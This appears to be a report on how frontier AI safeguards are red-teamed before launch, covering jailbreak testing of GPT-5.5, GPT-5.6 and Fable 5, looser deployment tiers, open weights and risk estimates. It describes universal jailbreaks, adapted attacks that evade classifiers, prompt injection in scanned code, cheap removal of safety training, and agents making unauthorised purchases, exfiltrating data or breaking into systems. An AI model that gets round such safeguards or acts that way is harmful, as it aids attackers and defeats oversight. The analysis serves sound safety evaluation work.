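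Some testing of early versions is deliberate. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development and had tried to get round early safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits these researchers, from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding blind spots that led to better filters. If they had seen only the finished system, they could have reported the same blind spots, but Anthropic could not have fixed them before launch.

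Late changes usually strengthen safeguards, because developers are responding to an attack that worked. But developers also loosen safeguards that block too much legitimate work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its outside advisers looked for ways the cyber safeguards would obstruct defenders, and recommended that much authorised vulnerability research stay available. A test of earlier safeguards can therefore make the launched product look weaker or stronger than it is.

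### Two early examples

In December 2024, this kind of mismatch caused a public argument about OpenAI's system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had run its dangerous-capability tests and outside red-teaming on a near-final snapshot. It thought the results still applied to the released model because later training had made only small improvements, such as better instruction following. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that the system card was not about the version of o1 that OpenAI released.

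OpenAI's reasoning is plausible for a capability such as chemistry knowledge, which a little extra training is unlikely to change much. It is less convincing for resistance to jailbreaks, because a model that follows instructions more closely might also follow an attacker's.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 drew on human red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers. How much such evidence shows about the launched safeguards depends on how the classifiers changed after the testing. In a research project Anthropic had published a few months earlier, for example, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype classifier system and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer and tested it mainly with automated attacks, so the 3,000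 hours of human testing were evidence about the stricter prototype.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that went unverified

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, which took experts six hours to develop. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration issue.

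Other outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards in separate red-teaming campaigns, which also included long agentic tasks. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns.

OpenAI's statement about the launch configuration covers only the jailbreaks from the separate campaigns. The system card does not say whether that configuration blocked UK AISI's jailbreak, so the two accounts do not show that the safeguards UK AISI broke were later fixed.

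UK AISI showed that skilled attackers could defeat a pre-launch version of the safeguards across the whole set of requests. This doesn't establish whether they could defeat the launched version, because the updates may have stopped the attack, slowed it down or missed it. It also took a specialist team six hours to find the jailbreak. An amateur might need far longer to find one, but hardly any time to use one someone else had published.

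OpenAI's statement establishes only that certain known attacks no longer worked. It does not cover new attacks, modified versions of the blocked ones, or attacks that OpenAI had not verified or had rated as less severe. The same limits apply to the biology safeguards. Expert red-teamers got harmful answers from the model itself, and OpenAI reports that the full launch configuration blocked the high-severity jailbreaks it had identified and verified.

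The configuration issue affected the test, and there is no evidence that it affected the product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* placed the issue "in the deployed version", which would have meant that the public was using a faulty version. OpenAI said the issue was in the version provided to UK AISI, but did not explain the cause. OpenAI's internal safety advisers found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model without UK AISI's verification.

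Six hours was a fairly good result by recent standards. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreak times for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in expert effort, which is probably the same comparison. The increase applied only to certain kinds of harmful request, so it is a loose guide to what to expect for cyber. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

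### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, released in July, UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and UK AISI tested again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch. Some allowed the model to complete long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and they did not seem to make the model less capable on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill.

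UK AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that judges answers, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would probably have needed longer, although OpenAI does not estimate how much longer.

By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. That expectation is better evidence about the launched product than OpenAI's fixes are, because each earlier set of fixes had been followed by another universal jailbreak, and the system card gives no reason to think that the last set was different.

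Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 from 3 June until shortly before the launch on 9 July. They had similar inside information and used an endpoint that mirrored the product's behaviour. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to their findings, so the system they tested in early June was probably rather different from the one they tested in July. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

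OpenAI gives before-and-after figures for only one attack, which came from its own automated red-teaming. The attack succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cyber benchmark at first and on none after further fixes. OpenAI called these safeguards its most robust yet, which may well be true even though experts with inside information could still defeat them within hours.

### A stand-in for Fable 5

Anthropic wanted many people to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards before release, but it let only a limited group attack Fable 5 itself. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a private bounty on Fable 5 and a public one on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. Both models had the same language-model classifier, but the activation probe had to be different, so Anthropic trained a second one for Opus 4.8 on the same data.

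The table compares the bounties with other tests that Anthropic reported in June.

| Tester | Model attacked | Safeguards | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | Similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | Fable 5's | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Similar to Fable 5's, first an earlier version and then the launch configuration | Five days to adapt one attack | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
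| UK AISI | Fable 5 | Final launch version | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, and some steps of agentic tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Final launch version | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Neither bounty produced a universal jailbreak. The two successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also had legitimate uses. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic decided to continue it as work paid by the hour, partly to keep participants interested.

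Anthropic listed several reasons for caution. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Verification requirements and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. Anthropic believed the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were similar to Fable 5's but acknowledged they were not identical.

The testing was also less thorough than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 public attempts represented about 1,000 hours of work, or 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably quick tries. Those hours were also divided among many people, which is different from having a few experts work on one problem for a week.

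Using Opus 4.8 was reasonable for testing the part of the system both models shared, since the tasks were within that model's abilities. But the bounty could not show how well Fable 5's own probe worked, or whether a more capable model would be easier to push through a task. The private bounty could have revealed either, but it had only a fiftieth as many attempts.

Most of the contracted testers also tested the stand-in. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware built and failed. ALICE found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the assigned tasks.

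Trajectory Labs had more success. It had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. The adapted attack produced an exploit for Firefox but was not universal. The jailbreaks Trajectory Labs found for simpler tasks did not carry over to other tasks either.

Anthropic's changes evidently disrupted the original attack, since it then needed five days of work, but they did not stop a determined team. If Anthropic had only replayed the original attack against the launch configuration, it might have recorded the problem as fixed.

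### UK AISI and the launch version of Fable 5

UK AISI, by contrast, attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single requests on subjects such as vulnerability discovery and exploitation. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

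The unnamed partner also tested the launch version, but it used 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful requests. The two results probably differ because of the attackers, since both faced the launch safeguards. A developer can train its classifiers on published jailbreaks, so a perfect score against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an expert who writes a new one.

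UK AISI's approach helps explain why its findings differ from the public bounty's, which the number of attempts alone does not easily explain. UK AISI used specialists and combined manual work with automated methods, which the bounty's rules largely prevented. The bounty suggests that casual attackers would have struggled. UK AISI's test is better evidence about skilled attackers, and it did not use a stand-in.

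Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as a failure. Attackers got single answers within a few hours, but after more than two days they still couldn't reliably complete long tasks. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. An attack that gets answers on several subjects but can't reliably complete long tasks may not qualify as universal.

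UK AISI warned against comparisons such as using its two days on Fable 5 and six hours on GPT-5.5 to conclude that Anthropic's safeguards were several times stronger. The Fable 5 results were interim, and the testing window was short. The institute also had to adapt its methods to a new kind of long agentic task, so some of the two days went into building the test.

In September, contracted testers attacked Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. These results apply more directly to the released model than most of the June results.

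However, the system card for Fable 5.1 describes no safeguard testing by UK AISI. eWeek reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from the institute's pre-release testing, and noted that a later review could not change the safeguards used at launch. Anthropic had removed one mismatch, the stand-in model, but had gone without the outside tester that had made the most progress against Fable 5's launch safeguards.

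### What a retest after the last change would need

To test its final safeguards, a developer has to stop changing them and then give testers the same model, classifiers, thresholds and prompts that users will get. The GPT-5.5 case shows that testers also need a way to confirm they have received the right version. One simple check would be to send the same mix of harmful and harmless requests to the testers' endpoint and to the system prepared for launch, and see whether both block the same ones.

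The retest should include every attack that worked before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of regression testing, in which the company checked a new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such tests can show that a fix failed or that an old weakness has returned, but they provide little evidence about how well the safeguards stop modified attacks. In their work with Anthropic, for example, the government testers produced an effective universal jailbreak by refining a weaker one.

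The people who broke the earlier version should therefore get time to adapt their attack, at least as long as the original took and preferably several times as long. For GPT-5.5 that would have meant a few days at most. That seems a small delay for a model whose safeguards had just failed on every request in the set. Trajectory Labs' experience with Fable 5 suggests allowing at least a week.

Some attacks should also be new to the developer. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks, without the production safeguards, half the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A retest of the whole system could similarly include a team that had not taken part in earlier rounds.

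Testers should have at least the access of an ordinary paying customer, including the API and the ability to start again after a block. Inside information like the information OpenAI gave UK AISI helps them find more weaknesses in a short time. But the time they take is then a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need, so it would be useful to have a second team work without inside information.

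The retest must also include harmless requests, to reveal any rise in over-refusal. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interfered with some routine coding.

Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a jailbreak and how serious it is. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but Anthropic decided that they involved only requests its policy allowed. Four of those sessions still ended in a working exploit, although Fable 5.1 did not produce it alone. Anthropic's decision may be correct under its policy, but a reader who saw only the final count would not know that it depended on Anthropic's judgement.

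After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Because existing tools improve, the same jailbreak can be rated lower a year later even if the safeguards are no better. A retest should therefore report how many attacks succeeded as well as how many were severe.

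Anthropic says that after the Amazon episode CAISI, an outside body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Testing both versions is the right way to find out what a change achieved. But Anthropic's announcement leaves out how long CAISI spent, which attacks it tried and how often they succeeded, so readers cannot tell how much the new classifier improved protection against techniques other than the one it was built to block.

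A retest may find another jailbreak, and fixing it would create another untested configuration. The developer then has to delay the launch for another round of testing, release the new fix untested, or release the version the testers attacked and disclose what they found. Anthropic chose the last option for Fable 5, publishing UK AISI's interim findings on the launch safeguards while the institute was still working on its attack.

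## Deployments with fewer safeguards than the version tested

The results of testing a model with its exact launch safeguards apply only to people who get those safeguards. Some customers have permission to use looser safeguards, others can turn filters down themselves, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters. Developers also change safeguards after launch, sometimes by mistake.

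### OpenAI's versions for cyber defenders

Security staff often need help that looks like an attack, such as writing an exploit to check that a patch works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme for them that the company began piloting when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By April the company was relying less on restricting its models and more on verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

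OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. For verified defenders, OpenAI loosened the classifiers, which still blocked activities such as stealing credentials or deploying malware. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

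OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for it, but the version for verified defenders did. That version then declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for doing so and tested it on a local service.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI trained specially for security work. OpenAI measured how often each version responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together.

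| Version | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference in this test because the model's safety training led it to refuse nearly all of the requests anyway. Daybreak Blue could still make a larger difference in practice. OpenAI introduced it because the safeguards were also blocking legitimate defensive work that the model was willing to do, and this test apparently included little of that work.

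A low completion rate is also a poor guide to what a permitted user can achieve. Retraining made GPT-5.6-Cyber much more willing to help, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, within the standard 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on another benchmark, ExploitGym, but worse at searching code for flaws and reporting them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports.

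Both permissive versions therefore have some published capability tests of their own. Safety tests were slower to appear. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and placed it at High, the second-highest level of its risk framework for cyber capability, but postponed the system card to "a later date". The existing GPT-5.6 card was no substitute on questions such as refusals, because the cyber version has different weights. OpenAI did better in November, when it published a system card with its launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It also limited GPT‑6 Cyber at first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

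Test results for these versions can go out of date quickly. In May, OpenAI said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Less than seven weeks later, it released an update it called "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Daybreak Blue is an alias, and OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the default snapshot, but OpenAI planned to offer the much stronger GPT-6 Astra through the same tier. A test of "Daybreak Blue" therefore means little unless the tester names the underlying model.

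### What OpenAI relies on instead

OpenAI replaces the missing safeguards with identity checks, account security, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved use. Since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make it harder for someone else to take over a vetted account.

Most of these measures are meant to keep the wrong people from getting access. They do less to prevent an honest user's agent from going too far. OpenAI acknowledges this danger, warning that reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment. Its coding tool, Codex, has a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before the agent takes them. But OpenAI left part of the protection to Daybreak customers. It strongly encouraged them to use this mode but did not require it, and it advised them to keep security work away from production systems and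 the open internet.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented its models from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. It does not specify which ones. If they included the cyber classifiers, a Daybreak Blue customer running a similar agent would lack some of that protection.

OpenAI also allows companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike to build the models into security products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some people who benefit from a permissive version will therefore never have applied to OpenAI. How much they can do with it depends on what the product lets them ask.

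### Anthropic's access tiers

Anthropic's equivalent once had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, and all three include recent Mythos models. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
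| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic changes only the cyber safeguards, so its biology safeguards apply in every tier. It also prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. The classifiers still run, and Anthropic warns members that the classifiers may sometimes block permitted work.

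Anthropic checks applicants more strictly when they ask for access with fewer safeguards. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe the work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest that it carries out background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outbound network traffic. It must also provide evidence of its security work. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access.

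Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. But organisations exempt from its retention rules for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with no retention. One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic was to notice attacks spread over many requests, which is harder without retained data.

In June, only a small group of Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Under these rules, a verified individual with an ordinary Pro subscription can now pay to use a Mythos model for defensive work. Risk estimates that assumed only a few carefully chosen organisations had access no longer cover everyone who has it.

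The Glasswing partners' version of Mythos 5 is the best documented of Anthropic's permissive deployments. Anthropic tested the model extensively with its cyber safeguards off, a setup close to the one the partners use. Anthropic's description of the three tiers includes no test results for any of them. Confirming that a vulnerability is real can involve writing code to exploit it, so a useful test of Defense Access would measure how much exploit development an account can get by describing the work as confirming a vulnerability.

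### Mythos behind a narrower interface

Some customers get results from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Since August, Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, has been able to run on Mythos 5. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who can receive only a suggested patch or an alert has far less opportunity to do so.

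The argument is reasonable, and a version with fewer safeguards around the model can still be a fairly safe product. But the protection then depends on the interface. A detailed list of flaws is useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code, so it matters whether the customer owns the code. The scanned code can also contain prompt injections. Anthropic mentioned measures to keep the model within its intended task but published no test of them with the announcement. Red-teaming the chat version of Mythos would not reveal either weakness.

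### Filters that depend on settings or accounts

Customers of Google's Gemini API can change some filters with a line of code, without the application that trusted access requires. As of late 2025, Google's developer documentation listed adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. All four were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. Google blocked certain other material, such as content that endangers children, whatever settings the customer chose.

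Microsoft chose a stricter default for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. According to its 2025 documentation, the standard filters blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium or high severity, in both prompts and answers. Customers could make the filters stricter or have them block only high-severity content, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off.

A test at default settings can therefore understate the protection a Gemini customer has, because Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default and the customer may have turned them on. It can overstate the protection of an Azure customer who has relaxed the filters.

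Google's thresholds for Gemini depend on how likely the content is to be harmful, while Microsoft's for Azure depend on how severe the harm is. A loose setting on Gemini may therefore let through a very dangerous answer because the filter assigned it too low a probability of harm to block it. On Azure, a loose setting may let through a moderately harmful answer even when the filter has identified it correctly. Published measurements of how much harmful output gets through at each setting seem to be scarce. To produce them, a tester would need to send the same harmful and harmless prompts to one model at every threshold.

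Users can also get weaker safeguards because a developer has misjudged who they are. OpenAI switched on GPT-6 Astra's protections for under-18s when it tested the model on hard cases involving teenagers, and Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. In deployment, these protections apply to people whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult version, which these scores don't cover. Estimating how well Astra protects teenagers in general also requires knowing how often the age prediction is right.

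### Open weights

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account checks. The model still has its safety training, but removing it can be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

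Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to limit misuse of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot released the weights in November, and every downloaded copy had been trained on the same filtered data.

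The reduction was modest, though. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so even with the filtering, the new one was far better at hacking. Much of that skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot would not have wanted to remove. Hosted classifiers such as Fable 5's can block far more, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

Someone with the weights could also try to train the model on material that was filtered out of its original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using small models whose training data had been filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt. Filtering may therefore protect less well against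 hacking, since an agent with internet access can look up many attack techniques as it works.

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can first modify the model itself and test the result. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High capability threshold. A model modified this way is much closer to what an attacker could use than the model with its refusals intact.

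### Government comparisons of Chinese and American models

Differences in hosting also affect comparisons between countries. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

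CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service were not tested. Of the four American models in the evaluation, only gpt-oss can be downloaded. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4, run on services where the developer can add filters, so the American and DeepSeek models did not necessarily have similar safeguards.

The comparison is a fair way to judge what an attacker can obtain, because anyone can run DeepSeek's models without filters, while nobody outside the American companies can do that with GPT-5. It is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its models to refuse. A better test of that would compare DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss, running both on the same servers without added filters.

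### Safeguards that changed after release

With a hosted model, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. The first change to Fable 5 came within two days of release and replaced the invisible limits on AI development work with a visible fallback. This was more honest, but it may have made the safeguard easier to bypass, because users could tell when they had triggered it.

Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June, because the American government had barred foreign nationals from using either model and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

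Anthropic announced one safeguard for Fable 5's return, the classifier aimed at the Amazon researchers' technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also describes the fix as a single filter. Anthropic also opened a scheme for researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock.

Fable 5 therefore returned with stricter cyber safeguards than it had in its launch tests, but they probably added little protection. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration that the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could have used one of those models instead.

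A faulty change can weaken safeguards much more abruptly. In July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model and was active for 16 hours. It said the update had brought back old instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

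The public record supports part of xAI's account. xAI published Grok's system prompts, and during the incident it deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The deletion suggests that instructions influenced the posts. But xAI blamed old code outside the published prompt, and its explanation of that code is based on its own investigation.

Even if xAI identified the trigger correctly, the model contributed to the failure. The instructions did not ask for praise of Hitler, and better safety training might have stopped Grok from producing it. Tests with the usual prompt could easily have missed this weakness. Testers would have been more likely to find it if they had also tried careless or hostile instructions, which an operator can introduce at any time without changing the weights.

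## Estimating deployed risk from a test of another configuration

Developers change safeguards too often, and offer too many versions of each model, to test every combination. The risk of an untested configuration therefore has to be estimated from a test of another one, usually with the safeguards off. The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers from one configuration often don't apply to another.

### The basic calculation

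Suppose a model without safeguards gives harmful answers to a share *c* of requests. Its developer then adds safeguards that block a share *b* of those answers. Where the safeguards apply, the rate of harmful answers falls to *c*(1 − *b*). If they cover only a share *s* of traffic, the rest keeps the old rate, so the overall rate is

*sc*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*c* = *c*(1 − *sb*).

If *c* is 10% and *b* is 95%, the deployed rate with full coverage is 0.5%. If a tenth of traffic has no safeguards, perhaps because some customers have switched a filter off, the rate rises to 1.45%. The covered traffic contributes 0.45 percentage points and the uncovered traffic contributes 1 point, or about 69% of the harm.

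Raising the filter's block rate from 95% to 99% lowers the total only to 1.09%, and even a perfect filter would leave 1%. Extending the existing filter to half of the uncovered traffic lowers the total further, to 0.975%.

A low success rate per attempt can also give little protection against someone who keeps trying. At 0.5% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

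### Block rates that don't carry over

In the formula, *b* is the share of harmful answers that the safeguards block. Testers often instead measure the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags. Suppose the model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, and the classifier flags 95 of the 100. Using 95% for *b* gives an estimated deployed rate of 0.5%. If the model refuses all five requests that the classifier misses, no harmful answer gets through. If it answers all five, the deployed rate is 5%, ten times the estimate. The second case is a real danger because the same disguise may fool both the model and the classifier.

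Stacked filters raise the same problem. If one filter blocks 95% and the other 90%, together they would cut a 10% rate to 0.05% if they work independently, but only to 0.5% if the second catches nothing that the first missed. This is why OpenAI trained its biology classifiers separately from the model's refusals.

Block rates also vary between models, as Anthropic's browser tests showed. OpenAI found a similar difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra and older models on office work, in settings designed to encourage mistakes such as unapproved purchases. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

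| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57%. Applying that reduction to Astra's 3.4% would have predicted about 1.4%, less than half of the 3.0% that OpenAI measured. Astra had probably learned in training to avoid many of the mistakes that the policy prevents, so there were fewer left for it to prevent.

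Astra's rates of data exfiltration and service disruption were slightly higher with the policy, though differences this small may well be due to chance. Larger reversals occurred with Sonnet 4.6, which did worse in child safety conversations with the claude.ai prompt, and with Fable 5, whose cyber fallback made it easier to hijack. In such cases *b* is negative, and the safeguards-off rate is lower than the deployed rate.

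### Attackers who choose and adapt

The formula assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly between covered and uncovered traffic. An attacker who knows of an uncovered route and can get access to it will use it, so the full safeguards-off rate of 10% applies to their requests. The formula also underestimates risk if risky use happens to be more common on that route. If the safeguards-off rate is 30% on the uncovered tenth of traffic and about 7.8% elsewhere, the average is still 10%, but the deployed rate is 3.35% instead of 1.45%. It is safer to estimate each route separately and, for determined attackers, to use the rate for the worst route they can reach.

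Attackers also rewrite requests that a filter blocks. Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly all ordinary attempts on ExploitBench, yet UK AISI got some answers past them within hours. If adapted attacks reduced the block rate in the invented example from 95% to 50%, the deployed rate with full coverage would rise tenfold, to 5%. Evaluators who report a block rate therefore need to state whose attacks it describes.

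The 63% figure for 200 attempts holds only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that attacks succeed once in 200 tries in every scenario. It could also mean that they always succeed in one scenario out of 200 and never in the others, in which case repeating an attack in the same scenario doesn't improve its chances. Most systems probably fall somewhere in between. For instance, at the single-attempt success rate measured on Opus 4.6 without safeguards, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but attackers still failed in all 200 about a fifth of the time.

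Extending a published figure to more attempts is therefore risky. On a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts. If an attacker repeated such attempts 200 times at each scenario, the success rate could be anywhere from 8.5%, if all the successes come from a few weak scenarios, to about 69%, if every scenario is equally weak. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often, while one whose account the developer closes after ten attempts would succeed less often.

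### When a test without safeguards gives a ceiling

In capability tests, the safeguards-off rate can be treated as the worst case, without using the formula, only if the tested weights are representative of the deployed model, the model makes a full effort and the testers are skilled. Treating the rate as an upper limit on how often harm occurs requires further conditions.

First, the deployment must not include anything that makes this particular harm more common, whether a safeguard, an operator's instructions, or a tool that the test left out. Developers have to check this separately for each harm.

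The test must also be at least as hard as real use in every respect that affects the result. Testers easily overlook language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, but gave 35 to the 375 translated ones, a rate of 9.3%. Even allowing for chance, the English result would have put the rate below about 4%. A small classifier labelled the answers and no native speakers checked them, so the exact percentages are doubtful, though the contrast with English is harder to dismiss.

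The rates have to use the same unit. A conversation with 20 answers has 20 chances to fail, so a ceiling of 0.5% per answer allows a higher failure rate per conversation. If each answer independently had a 0.5% chance of being harmful, nearly 10% of such conversations would contain a harmful answer.

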